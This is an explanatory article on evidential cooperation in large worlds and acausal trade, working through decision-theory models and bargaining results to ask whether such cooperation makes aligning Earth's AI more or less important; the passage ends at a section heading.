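# Cooperation with civilizations beyond causal reach and the value of AI alignment

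## Aligned and misaligned successors in a very large universe

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence that pursues the goals its makers would endorse. The usual case for it is that a very capable system might one day control the planet's future and, through space travel, how everything within reach is used, so its goals matter a great deal. A small literature in decision theory complicates this case. The universe may hold an enormous number of other civilizations, nearly all of them too far away to exchange signals with us. Some theories of rational choice imply that we can cooperate with them anyway, each side furthering the other's values without contact. If those theories are right, does aligning Earth's AI matter more, less or the same?

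An AI that cares nothing for human goals might still make the same bargains with distant civilizations as an aligned AI, and some of the benefits might serve human values elsewhere, which would make alignment less important. But human values may gain much more from such cooperation when the AI in charge of Earth's resources shares them, which would make alignment more important. The effects may also be too small or too uncertain to change anyone's priorities. All of this depends on a claim about cosmology and a more contentious claim about rational choice.

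### How much of the universe is out of reach

Our civilization's causal reach is the part of the universe that signals or ships from Earth could ever affect. It is limited because the expansion of space is accelerating. Light that leaves Earth today will never reach a sufficiently distant galaxy, because the remaining distance grows too fast.

Davis (2025), in *The Expanding Universe*, puts the edge of the observable universe at about 46 billion light-years, but the region we can affect is much smaller. Galaxies at a redshift of about 1.8, whose light has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength, are now crossing our event horizon. We see them as they were billions of years ago and will never see them as they are today. As Starobinsky explains in *Future and Origin of our Universe*, we can also never travel to galaxies beyond this horizon or send them a message, so the volume our civilization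 may affect is finite. In the cosmological model behind Davis's figures, a galaxy at that redshift is about 16 billion light-years away today, which leaves roughly 4 percent of the observable universe, by volume, within causal reach.

The observable universe is only the part whose light has had time to reach us. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes a 2011 estimate, made with 99 percent confidence, that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times as large, and reports no known proposal from cosmologists for an upper bound. On those numbers, we can reach at most about half a percent of the whole. The fraction could be vanishingly small, because a universe with the simplest topology is infinite unless space curves positively.

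The event horizon depends on dark energy behaving as the standard model assumes. According to *Fundamental Aspects of the Expansion of the Universe and Cosmic Horizons*, a universe that expands forever has such a horizon if and only if it has a positive cosmological constant. If dark energy faded away, more distant places might come within reach after an immense wait.

The argument also needs a great many agents, some of whom think about decisions much as we do. An infinite space with matter spread evenly through it would supply them. So would cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely rapidly. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin argue that inflation implies infinitely many civilizations exactly like ours and infinitely many that differ from ours in any way that physical law permits. The many-worlds interpretation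 of quantum mechanics would also supply them, because it holds that every quantum event splits the world into branches that cannot communicate afterwards. Physicists are divided over this interpretation, with support between 10 and 50 percent in some informal polls. Any one of these kinds of parallel universe is enough for the argument, although popular accounts tend to confuse them, as Tegmark complains in *Many Worlds in Context* (2009).

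Someone unsure about all of them may still have reason to act as though the universe is large. Oesterheld (2017) points out in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, the founding paper on the subject, that if our choices are tied to those of many distant agents, our choices matter far more in a large universe than in a small one, so even a 50 percent credence in the large one should dominate the decision. The argument fails for some values, such as wanting to raise average welfare. A person with that goal has more influence over the average if there are few others, and so should lean towards acting as though the universe is small.

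### The prisoner's dilemma against a near copy

The claim about rational choice is easiest to see in a two-player game. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who plays a prisoner's dilemma against her psychological twin. The two cannot communicate, but they know that they reason in the same way. Each must cooperate or defect, and the dollar payoffs stand for whatever the players care about.

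| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $1,000,000 each | You get nothing, twin gets $1,001,000 |
| **You defect** | You get $1,001,000, twin gets nothing | $1,000 each |

Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the act that causes the best outcome. Your choice has no effect on what your twin does in the other room, and whatever the twin does, you are $1,000 better off defecting, so you defect. The twin reasons the same way, and you each leave with $1,000.

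Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. Let *p* be the probability that the twin cooperates given that you cooperate, and *q* the probability that the twin cooperates given that you defect. Cooperating has an expected value of $1,000,000 × *p*, and defecting has an expected value of $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000, because a defector gets the extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. Cooperating is therefore better whenever *p* − *q* is greater than 0.001. If the twin is an exact copy in identical surroundings, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so an evidential theorist cooperates. She defects, as a causal theorist would, against a stranger whose decision has nothing to do with hers, because *p* then equals *q*.

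Near copies fall in between. Oesterheld imagines players who differ only in a lost childhood memory, in their skill at basketball, or in the typeface in which they read the rules of the game. None of this should affect their reasoning much, so *p* − *q* stays close to 1, but it shrinks as the differences accumulate. The quantity *p* − *q* is a simple measure of acausal influence, the degree to which one agent's choice is evidence about, or logically tied to, the choice of another agent it cannot physically affect. Distant civilizations are near copies at best, and much of the later disagreement is about how large *p* − *q* is for agents unlike ourselves.

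Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that more than one physical system may compute. The agent chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, you and your twin follow the same reasoning, so if yours ends in cooperation, so does your twin's. Under this theory, you therefore cooperate and receive the million.

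The evidential and functional theories agree about the twin but disagree about the smoking lesion problem. Suppose that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Refraining would be evidence that you do not have the lesion, so a simple evidential theorist refrains. That looks like a mistake, since it gives up a pleasure and prevents nothing. The functional theorist smokes, because the lesion does not compute her decision and so does not depend on it as the twin's choice does. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that the urge to smoke already provides all the relevant evidence about the lesion, so the act adds none.

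Functional decision theory has its own difficulty, which bears more directly on distant civilizations. Its advice is clear when two agents compute exactly the same function, but much less clear when their functions are merely similar. For an opponent whose decisions are 80 percent correlated with the agent's, *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) has the agent suppose that the opponent matches her choice with probability 0.8. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating is then worth $800,000 and defecting $201,000. But this assumes the correlation instead of deriving it. In an ordinary physical model, the twin's policy does not follow from the agent's, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) concludes that the theory would need something like a formal account of logical causality to make it follow. Evidential decision theory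 at least has a definite quantity to estimate, though estimating it may be hard.

Academic opinion leans towards the causal side. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which Lewis showed in 1979 to have the same structure as the twin dilemma. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, and the other two camps take only the closed one. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30 percent favoured taking both boxes and about 20 percent favoured one, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. Oesterheld finds the arguments against the causal theory much more convincing than those for it, but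 anyone who accepts cooperation with distant civilizations sides with a minority of the specialists.

A causal decision theorist can justify cooperation in some cases. If she knows that someone will copy her tomorrow and make the copies play against each other, she has a causal reason to commit today to cooperating, because the copies will inherit the commitment. This argument doesn't apply to civilizations whose ways of thinking don't derive from hers. Oesterheld thinks a weaker version may apply under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where branches that have yet to split off will descend from the present one.

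The idea of cooperating because others reason alike is older than functional decision theory. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, called it superrationality. He argued that if reason dictates an answer to a symmetric problem, it dictates the same answer to everyone, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. So either all rational players cooperate or all defect, and each does better if all cooperate. He tested this on twenty friends, each of whom sent in one move to play against the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector facing a cooperator got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, and by Hofstadter's account the cooperators he heard from did so for the wrong reasons.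 So general cleverness is not enough to make one person's choice strong evidence about another's. With these payoffs, the evidence would need to be fairly strong. If a player expects an opponent to match her move with the same probability whichever move she makes, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only when that probability is above five in seven. Oesterheld accordingly bases his case on similar decision procedures rather than on shared rationality.

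### Cooperation without contact

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Oesterheld first called multiverse-wide superrationality, applies superrational reasoning to a large universe. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which did some of the research, uses the current name in the title of its *Overview*. ECL means promoting the values of distant agents because doing so is evidence that agents who reason similarly promote yours. For example, a civilization that has almost run out of suffering to prevent might put some of its resources into art that others prize, and take its own choice as evidence that art-lovers elsewhere are relieving suffering. Whether the evidence extends to agents with different values is disputed. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) expects agents to be much more correlated with those who share their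 values.

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who have no contact, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other does in return. The parties cannot rely on reputation, retaliation or an outside enforcer. According to the LessWrong forum's entry on *acausal trade*, each agent keeps to the deal because it knows that the other can somehow predict its behaviour. For instance, each might know the other's source code and cooperate if and only if the other does. The problem is an infinite regress, since the first agent must work out what the second will do, which depends on what the first will do. Computer scientists have shown that programs able to read each other's code can sometimes avoid this regress and cooperate.

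ECL does not require agents to model each other in such detail. An agent who knows that others reason as she does can infer that their decisions correlate with hers, and so treat her own decision as evidence of theirs. Writers disagree about how deeply this differs from acausal trade. Oesterheld suggests that superrational cooperation may be a special case of acausal trade in which similarity makes mutual modelling unnecessary. Others regard similarity and prediction as separate reasons to cooperate, each with its own requirements, and some reply that predicting a person is just another way for two decisions to become correlated. Either way, humans cannot predict an alien mind in any detail, so ECL is the form they might practise now, while discussions of acausal trade usually concern superintelligent AI.

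### Universe-wide values and the two kinds of successor

None of this gives someone a reason to act if they are indifferent to what happens far away. *Implications of ECL* (Finnveden 2023) says you have "universe-wide values" if a large enough effect of your actions beyond causal reach would dominate your view of which action was best. A person who wants there to be less suffering, wherever it occurs, has such values. A person who cares only about Earth does not, and places no value on what a distant civilization does in its own region, unless it induces an AI on Earth to treat humans better. Many people fall in between, and Finnveden thinks the advice then applies to whichever part of their values is universe-wide.

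The condition also applies to the other side. Oesterheld imagines a species, the Namuhs, who reason superbly about decision theory but care only about Namuhs. They live under physical laws that we could not reproduce, so we could do nothing for them. Their skill in reasoning is therefore irrelevant, and we can cooperate only with agents who care what happens in regions other than their own.

A successor is whatever agent or society ends up deciding how the resources reachable from Earth are used, and distant civilizations have their own successors. An aligned successor pursues values that its creators would endorse. A misaligned successor is an AI whose values differ greatly from what its creators intended. Finnveden draws the same distinction, under which an alien AI that pursues its makers' values counts as aligned even if humans would find its goals pointless or repellent.

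This usage reflects a real difference. An aligned AI carries forward the values of an evolved species, and Finnveden expects evolved species to have minds and face decisions more like ours than misaligned AIs do. This makes the case for acausal influence over evolved species stronger. A separate category for misaligned AIs is also useful in practice because humanity may soon build one, which would give us unusual opportunities to benefit or harm its values.

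With these terms, the opening question becomes a comparison between a future in which Earth has an aligned successor and one in which it has a misaligned successor, both judged by humanity's universe-wide values. Oesterheld argues that the values Earth's successor starts with matter even if every successor that accepts ECL ends up serving the same compromise among everyone's values, because each AI's original values help to determine that compromise. If *m* equally powerful civilizations take part, each shifts the common goal by only 1/*m* by aligning its AI, but *m* AIs then pursue that goal. The total effect is therefore as large as if the civilization had aligned one AI that cooperated with nobody, and gains from cooperation could make it larger. Oesterheld is not certain of this argument, and allows that AIs might give extra weight to the values of the species that originally held power,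 even where those species failed to align them.

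## How civilizations that never meet can gain from cooperating

Gains from trade are how much better off each party is, by its own values, than if it had acted alone. On Earth, they usually come from exchanging goods. Oesterheld argues that civilizations can get these gains without exchanging anything if each one devotes part of its own region to what the others want.

### From correlated choices to a common goal

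Take again the civilization with little suffering left to prevent and the distant art-lover whose world is full of misery. Suppose each could use some of its resources to achieve either 1 unit of value by its own standards or 100 units by the other's. If they reason alike, each gives up 1 unit for a good chance of 100. The deal depends on their wanting different things. Two civilizations that both wanted to reduce suffering would have nothing to offer each other, since each would already be doing what the other wants.

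Oesterheld extends this to *n* agents whose decisions are perfectly correlated and whose goals are unrelated, so that a benefit to one is neutral for the rest. Each can produce *b*(own) for herself, or *b*(other) for each of *k* randomly chosen members of the group. If all of them help, there are *n* acts of helping, and each agent has a *k*/*n* chance of benefiting from any one of them. She therefore expects *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b*(other), which is *k* × *b*(other), and should help whenever this exceeds *b*(own). She gives her own values no priority in this decision. The number of agents outside the group who refuse to help doesn't matter, because they would refuse whatever she did. Oesterheld calls the assumption of perfect symmetry unrealistic and offers the calculation only as an illustration.

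An agent can gain from cooperating even if the agents she helps are not the ones who help her. In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Chi and Aldred (2024) describe three agents who think alike. A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. No two of them can help each other. But if A sees her choice as one between keeping and giving, and expects C to see C's own choice the same way, her giving is evidence that C gives too. If all three give, A receives $7 instead of $1, B receives $4 instead of $1, and C receives $5 instead of $2.

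Cooperation is more fragile in a chain that has a beginning. Oesterheld imagines a long line of players who can each keep $2 or give $5 to the next in line. A player who doesn't know her place probably has someone before her who could give to her, so she should give. But if everyone knows their place, the first player has no reason to give, because nobody can give to her. The second player foresees this and keeps her money too, and so does each player after her. Players can avoid this by sticking to the policy they would have chosen before learning their place, an approach decision theorists call updatelessness.

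Real civilizations would also differ in what they own and can do. Oesterheld illustrates the problem with three players whose decisions are strongly correlated and who can send each other cake but cannot talk. The numbers in brackets are how much each player values her share.

| | Value of one strawberry cake | Value of one vanilla cake | Starts with | Could end with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (3) | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla (5) |
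| **Player 2** | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla (3) | 1 strawberry (4) |
| **Player 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry (1) | 2 vanilla (2) |

Everyone gains from this division, but everyone would also gain from infinitely many others. So if player 1 sends player 2 some strawberry cake, it is unclear what player 1 should infer about the cake she will receive.

Oesterheld proposes that all the players adopt a common goal, which he calls a compromise utility function, and each do her part in achieving it. He requires only that if every player likes one prospect at least as much as another, the function ranks it at least as high. A version of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that any such function is a weighted sum of the players' own utility functions, *λ*₁*u*₁ + *λ*₂*u*₂ + … + *λₙuₙ*. If every player's utility adds up across regions, as it does for someone who wants the greatest total welfare, so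 does the weighted sum. Each civilization can then maximize the sum in its own region without knowing exactly what the others are doing.

Some values do not add up in this way. If someone wants at least one proof of a certain theorem to exist somewhere, your proof helps only if no one else has found one. Such cases call for coordination, which is difficult without contact. In one of Oesterheld's examples, 20 players can each win a billion dollars, but only if exactly five of them reply to a letter. The best strategy they can all adopt is to reply with probability 1/4, which succeeds only about 20 percent of the time.

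Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, so a player could give her own values extra weight. Oesterheld argues against this, because players who reason as she does would favour their own values too. Suppose each of two players sometimes has to choose between *x* units for herself and slightly more than *x* for the other. If both favour themselves, each takes the *x* units and ends up with less than if both had been impartial.

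Impartial weights are hard to define. One could rescale every utility function to run from 0 to 1 and add them up, but then a millionaire who compromised with a beggar would spend half her fortune on his wishes and get little back, so she would have no reason to take part. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain, though he leaves open how to measure it. Such weights may not exist. In the cake example, unless there are ties, maximizing a weighted sum would give each of the two flavors entirely to one player, so at least one of the three players would get nothing.

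The timing of the agreement on weights also matters. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will each control a distant cake machine. One values strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other the reverse. Each can send herself a cake or send the other agent one that is 20 percent larger. If either flavour is equally likely and they agree beforehand to send everything to whoever likes the flavour more, each expects 2.2 units of value, compared with 1.5 if they keep their own cakes. Once they learn that the machines make vanilla, the strawberry-lover would rather back out. Both do better in expectation if they commit before they learn the flavour.

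### Where the gains come from

An example with two civilizations, A and B, shows when civilizations can benefit from a compromise. Each controls 100 units of resources in its own region and cares about what happens in both regions. The table compares four situations that differ only in what the resources can produce. The last column gives the acausal influence at which cooperating breaks even. As in the twin dilemma, this influence is measured by how much more likely the other side is to cooperate if you do.

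| What resources can produce | Value to each, acting alone | Value to each, if both cooperate | Break-even influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit makes 1 of your own good or 3 of the other's | 100 | 300 | 0.33 |
| Value is the square root of the resources spent on a good in each region; both split evenly | 10 | 14.1 | 0.41 |
| One unit makes 1 of either good, or a joint project worth 0.7 to each side | 100 | 140 | 0.43 |
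| One unit makes 1 of either good, with no joint projects | 100 | 100 | 1 |

In the first row, A and B both gain because each one's region is better suited to producing what the other wants. Each therefore does best by working entirely for the other.

The second row has no difference in costs, but returns diminish within each region. If A has spent all 100 units on its own good and shifts one to B's good, A loses about 0.05 and B gains 1. The first gifts are therefore worth making even if A's influence over B is barely above 0.05. The rate worsens as A gives more, until A loses as much from a further gift as B gains.

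In the third row, one project serves both sides. A society that is both happy and artistically rich might achieve a little less of each than a society that specializes in it, yet be worth more in total. Such projects become more attractive as the number of value systems grows. In Oesterheld's formula, something worth 4 units to each of five value systems ranks above something worth 10 units to one.

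In the last row, the costs are equal and the values are linear, meaning that the hundredth unit of a good is worth as much as the first. A gives up exactly one unit for every unit B gains, so cooperation can't leave both with more than they started with. It can also leave one side worse off. If A hands over half its resources and B hands over nothing, A ends up with 50 and B with 150. With any influence below 1, each side expects to lose from the exchange.

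The last row matters because some people's values are close to linear. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible may value a second galaxy full of it as much as the first. She can still gain from differences in what each side can produce easily or from joint projects, but not from diminishing returns in her own values. But if the other side has diminishing returns, she can give it the few resources it values most and receive resources it hardly misses.

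### Bargaining without a negotiating table

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), the main formal study of the subject, opens with a similar case. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's values are linear, while Bob's have diminishing returns in each region. If each works only for their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.16. If each instead spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's, she gets about 11.3 and he gets about 3.85. Both gain, even though Bob spends most of his resources on Alice's values.

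Each party can give up some of one side's value to produce some of the other's, at a rate that depends on how it currently uses its resources. In general, if the two parties' rates differ, both can gain by shifting resources in opposite directions. A party that has been working only for itself can often give the other a small amount of value while losing almost none of its own, as in the square-root case. But if its rate worsens very quickly as it gives more, hardly any gain is available.

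Treutlein also proves a result that Oesterheld had left as a conjecture. When values add up across regions and options vary smoothly, parties who maximize different weighted sums of everyone's values always miss some possible gain. If they all maximize the same sum, with positive weight on everyone, no one can gain further without someone else losing. So if each civilization favours its own values even slightly, all of them could do better.

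Treutlein rejects finding the weights by rescaling everyone's utility function, though, including a popular method that gives every function the same variance. In his counterexample, one player can give up 1 unit to give the other 3, and the other has no way to repay her. Maximizing the rescaled sum would still require her to make the gift. A rational player would decline, so he requires that a compromise leave every party better off than it would have been otherwise.

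To choose among the compromises that meet this condition, he uses the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It is the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. In the example of Alice and Bob, this product is (Alice's value − 10) × (Bob's value − 3.16), and maximizing it gives the division above. The solution doesn't require comparing Alice's units with Bob's, since doubling the scale of either leaves the choice unchanged. It also follows from a short list of plausible axioms, one of which is that removing options the parties would not have chosen must not change the result.

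Civilizations that cannot talk need a focal point, an answer that each would pick because it expects the others to pick it. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could be one, because it is simple and several independent lines of reasoning lead to it. Part of his evidence is that Google Scholar searches return more than ten times as many papers on it as on its main rival, although he grants that Nash's fame may explain some of this. He offers no proof that aliens would find the same solution natural, so that remains a matter of judgement.

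#### Uncertainty about who is out there

Alice and Bob know each other's values and resources, but distant civilizations don't. Treutlein therefore gives each civilization a type, which stands for its values and what it is able to do. All civilizations start with the same probabilities for the various types, and each then updates on its own. In a very large universe, what a civilization does at home adds almost nothing to the total it cares about, so it should accept a compromise if

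A civilization expects to gain from cooperation if its credence in other types, multiplied by what it gains when they cooperate, is greater than its credence in its own type, multiplied by what it loses when its own type cooperates.

If there are several other types, the left side is a sum over them. The losses count because a civilization's decision is evidence about what others with the same values decide, and those civilizations also give something up when they cooperate.

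A civilization that takes its own existence as evidence that its values are common will expect to gain less from cooperating. Two of Treutlein's examples have two types of civilization, and each type thinks a random civilization probably shares its values. His formulas give the following gains over acting alone if the compromise is the Nash solution.

| Credence that another civilization holds the other values | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources |
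|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns, halving the credence from 1/2 to 1/4 removes most of the gain, partly because each side expects less from the other's cooperation and partly because each therefore gives less. Logarithmic returns diminish much faster, so even a small share of a vast stock of resources is worth a lot, and the gains shrink less. The size of the gains thus depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish by distant agents' values, and we know very little about that.

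All of this assumes that the civilizations start from the same probabilities. Treutlein warns that the analysis might break down completely without that assumption.

#### Equilibria between correlated agents

In game theory, a compromise usually has to be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would do better by changing her action while the others keep theirs. In Treutlein's model, where values add up across regions, the only such equilibrium is essentially for every civilization to ignore the others and pursue its own values in its own region. Nash equilibrium does not account for the possibility that one player's choice is evidence about another's.

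He therefore uses dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A dependency equilibrium consists of the players' shared beliefs about what everyone will do, which may treat their actions as correlated. Any action that a player might take under these beliefs must be at least as good for her as every alternative, given what she could infer about the others from her own choice. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies if the players believe that they will make the same choice.

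Cooperation can work among many players even when it would fail between two. In one of Treutlein's games there are two equally likely types of player. A cooperative act gives 2 units to each type, while a selfish act gives 3 to the player's own type and nothing to the other. With two players, each expects 4 units from cooperating and 4.5 from acting selfishly, even if their choices match perfectly. Each additional player adds half a unit to the expected gain from cooperating, while the amount a player directly gives up by cooperating stays at 1 unit, so cooperation can be an equilibrium with ten players.

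Treutlein's central result, which extends one of Spohn's, is that any outcome at least as good for every type as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore also a dependency equilibrium if the fallback is for everyone to act alone. To prove the central result, he constructs beliefs under which any player who departs from the plan should expect the others to go back to acting alone, so departing leaves her no better off.

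The result shows that evidential reasoners could consistently cooperate if they held such beliefs, but it assumes those beliefs rather than deriving them. Acting alone is also a dependency equilibrium, as are many mediocre compromises, so the concept does little to narrow down what distant civilizations will do. Treutlein also proves that if the players' actions are independent, only Nash equilibria remain. The case for cooperation therefore depends on whether the actions of civilizations with different values are correlated.

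Some civilizations might also leave the others out, because the Nash solution sometimes gives a subgroup less than its members could get by cooperating only among themselves. Treutlein proves that a stable compromise always exists if values are additive and any breakaway group expects outsiders to respond in the way that hurts it most while still serving their own interests efficiently. If outsiders would instead go back to acting alone, there may be no stable compromise.

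### Deals between unequal parties

Treutlein's equilibria don't specify what counts as the same choice for players in very different situations. A human researcher and an alien government may have no concrete actions that obviously correspond. Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, suggests looking for the analogy in the method each party uses to decide. Each party looks for a joint plan that assigns everyone an action and that lets each expect to do better than if it had simply pursued its own values. The plan should also be fair and easy for others to find independently. Your decision to use this method is then analogous to another agent's decision to use it, even if the plan is for you to write an essay and for her to redesign a power station.

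In one of his examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. Each thinks that following the method makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If the plan is for Bob to transfer $2.33, Alice expects to gain 0.5 × $2.33 − $1, or about $0.17, and Bob expects to gain the same amount, 0.5 × $5 − $2.33. Many other transfers would also benefit both, but equal gains are a natural choice.

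More generally, let *c*(AB) be the influence that Alice believes she has over Bob, and *c*(BA) the influence that he believes he has over her. Under the plan, Alice loses *l*(A) to give Bob *g*(B), and Bob loses *l*(B) to give Alice *g*(A). Alice gains if *c*(AB) × *g*(A) > *l*(A), and Bob gains if *c*(BA) × *g*(B) > *l*(B). If one of them can scale their contribution up or down, some version of the deal benefits both exactly when

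*c*(AB) × *c*(BA) × [*g*(A)/*l*(B)] × [*g*(B)/*l*(A)] > 1.

Each term in brackets is how much one party can do for the other per unit of its own loss. In the example, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 5 = 1.25, so a deal exists.

In a large universe the condition changes, because Alice's choice is also evidence about everyone who shares her values. In Finnveden's example, Alice is one of a vast number of agents who want only paperclips, and Bob is one of a vast number who want only staples. Where Alice lives, a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1, so she can make six staples for every paperclip she forgoes. Where Bob lives, both cost $6. Each thinks they have an influence of 0.1 over agents of the other kind. With only the two of them, the product would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 6, or 0.06, and no deal would be possible.

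But Alice also has an influence of only 0.2 over other paperclip-makers, and Bob the same over other staple-makers. Most of what Alice stands to lose is the paperclips that these distant allies would have made, and she has only a weak influence on that as well. So the left side of the condition has to be divided by *c*(AA) × *c*(BB), the influence that each side has over its own kind:

(0.1 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.2) × 6 = 1.5.

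This is above 1, so a deal is possible. Weak influence doesn't prevent a deal, provided it is not much weaker over agents with other values than over agents who share yours. The number of agents on each side doesn't matter either, because the terms can be unequal enough to offset a difference in numbers.

Finnveden expects the ratio of influences to be below 1 in any reasonable situation, since agents should generally have more influence over those who resemble them. If so, no deal is possible between agents with linear values and equal costs, because the gains per unit of loss multiply to exactly 1. For anyone to benefit, differences in costs, diminishing returns or joint projects have to make up for agents' weaker influence over those with different values.

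#### A population of a million

Chi and Aldred reach a similar conclusion with a toy model of 1,000,000 agents. Of these, 10,000 share your values, and you are indifferent to the values of the other 990,000. Each agent can produce either $1 worth of what it values or $3 worth spread evenly over the values of all the agents. Your choice raises the probability that an agent with your values makes the same choice by 0.002, and the probability for any other agent by 0.001.

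| Source of value, by your own lights | If you keep the $1 | If you share the $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Your own act | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Agents who share your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| **Total** | **about $21** | **about $30** |

Sharing is better, and almost all of its value comes from agents who don't share your values. But if your influence over those agents were 0.0005 instead of 0.001, sharing would bring only about $15, and keeping the dollar would be better. With a threefold advantage from sharing, your influence over agents with different values must be at least roughly a third of your influence over those who share yours for sharing to be better.

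The absolute level of influence matters little in a large enough population but does matter for small groups. If only 100 agents in the million shared your values, keeping the dollar would be worth about $1.20 to you and sharing it about $0.30. Agents with rare values would then have no reason to join in, which conflicts with the model's assumption that your sharing makes them more likely to share as well. Another assumption is that everyone faces the same choice and knows how to produce what others value.

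Finnveden's method has a comparable weakness, because it compares following the plan only with acting alone. He describes a game in which two players can each gain $2 by cooperating in a way that costs a third player $2. If all three cooperate, they have $3 to divide. That is too little to give the first two players the $2 each that they could get without the third, while leaving her no worse off than if nobody had cooperated. The method would recommend a plan that benefits all three, but the first two can do better by ignoring her. This is again the problem of breakaway groups, and Finnveden has no general solution to it.

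### How well anyone can know what distant agents want

In all of these models, an agent who decides to help others succeeds. In practice, it would have to work out their values without ever observing them. According to Oesterheld, the most promising evidence comes from the study of biological and cultural evolution. If certain pressures tend to produce certain values in intelligent social species, human values are evidence of what those pressures produce elsewhere. Because only agents who accept this kind of cooperation and care about distant regions take part, the most relevant evidence is what humans with those two traits tend to value on a cosmic scale. A distant civilization could estimate our values in the same way, starting from its own history.

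Oesterheld claims only that this provides "at least weak evidence" about what the other participants want. We cannot formally describe even our own goals, and he doesn't expect us to have a formal description of theirs in the foreseeable future, so any compromise we act on now will have to be vague and qualitative. If we are very uncertain about what a value system contains, it will also have little effect on our decisions, however much weight it deserves in principle. Chi and Aldred are somewhat more optimistic. They think humans today would find it nearly impossible to work out an alien civilization's exact values, but can fairly safely guess that agents who take part in such cooperation would rather have more resources than fewer.

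Ignorance on this scale reduces the gains from cooperation. A civilization might be able to produce three times as much of what others want as of what it wants itself, using the same resources. But if it guesses their values correctly only a third of the time, and its wrong guesses are worthless, that advantage disappears. And if civilizations are predictably bad at helping one another, none has much reason to try.

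For now, Oesterheld relies on rules of thumb that require little knowledge of anyone's values. He suggests leaving a resource to other common value systems if it is very valuable to them but only mildly useful to you. He also suggests looking for things that many value systems want, and avoiding disputes in which equally powerful participants would take opposite sides, because their efforts would cancel out. Finally, he recommends making sure that our descendants cooperate in this way, since they will be smarter and better able to find out what distant civilizations want.

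## Whether our choices are evidence about agents with different values

Even if we knew exactly what distant agents wanted, we would have no reason to provide it unless doing so was evidence that agents with other values were serving ours. If our decisions correlate only with those of agents who share our values, then spending resources on other goals is evidence that more of those agents are doing the same, but not that anyone is serving our goals in return. We would do better to pursue our own goals. In Treutlein's model, a civilization that is certain all the others are of its own type has nobody to trade with. Oesterheld allows one exception, which is that agents with identical values can still gain by dividing up the work when their goals call for coordination.

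The priority of alignment wouldn't change either. An evidential decision theorist might take her work on alignment as evidence that a vast number of near copies of her are working on it too, which makes the work look far more valuable. But the same is true of anything else she might do, so the ranking of her options stays roughly the same. Similarly, if the AI in charge of Earth's resources correlates only with agents that share its values, this kind of cooperation doesn't affect how an aligned successor compares with a misaligned one. Only trade based on detailed prediction could still make a difference.

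### How much weaker the influence can be

As in the example of the paperclip-makers, the gains from cooperation depend on our relative influence, which is our influence over agents with other values as a fraction of our influence over those who share ours. Treutlein notes that his model can treat doubts about whether other agents are similar enough to cooperate as doubts about whether agents of that type exist. Weak influence therefore reduces the gains in the same way as rarity does. In his example of two types of civilization with equal resources, if the types are equally common and returns are square-root, the gain over acting alone is √(1 + *r*²) − 1, where *r* is the relative influence. The last column applies the same reasoning to logarithmic returns.

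| Relative influence | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41% | 93% |
| 50% | 12% | 45% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.7% |

If values are linear, the gains must come from differences in what each side can produce. When both sides have a relative influence of 10 percent, Finnveden's condition for a deal requires the product of their benefit-to-loss ratios to exceed 100. If the two sides are alike, each must be able to give the other more than ten units for every unit it gives up. The dispute is therefore about how large the relative influence is. At 50 percent, cooperation would be valuable in many situations, while at 1 percent it would be almost irrelevant unless the benefits were extraordinarily large relative to the losses.

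### Reasons to expect correlation across values

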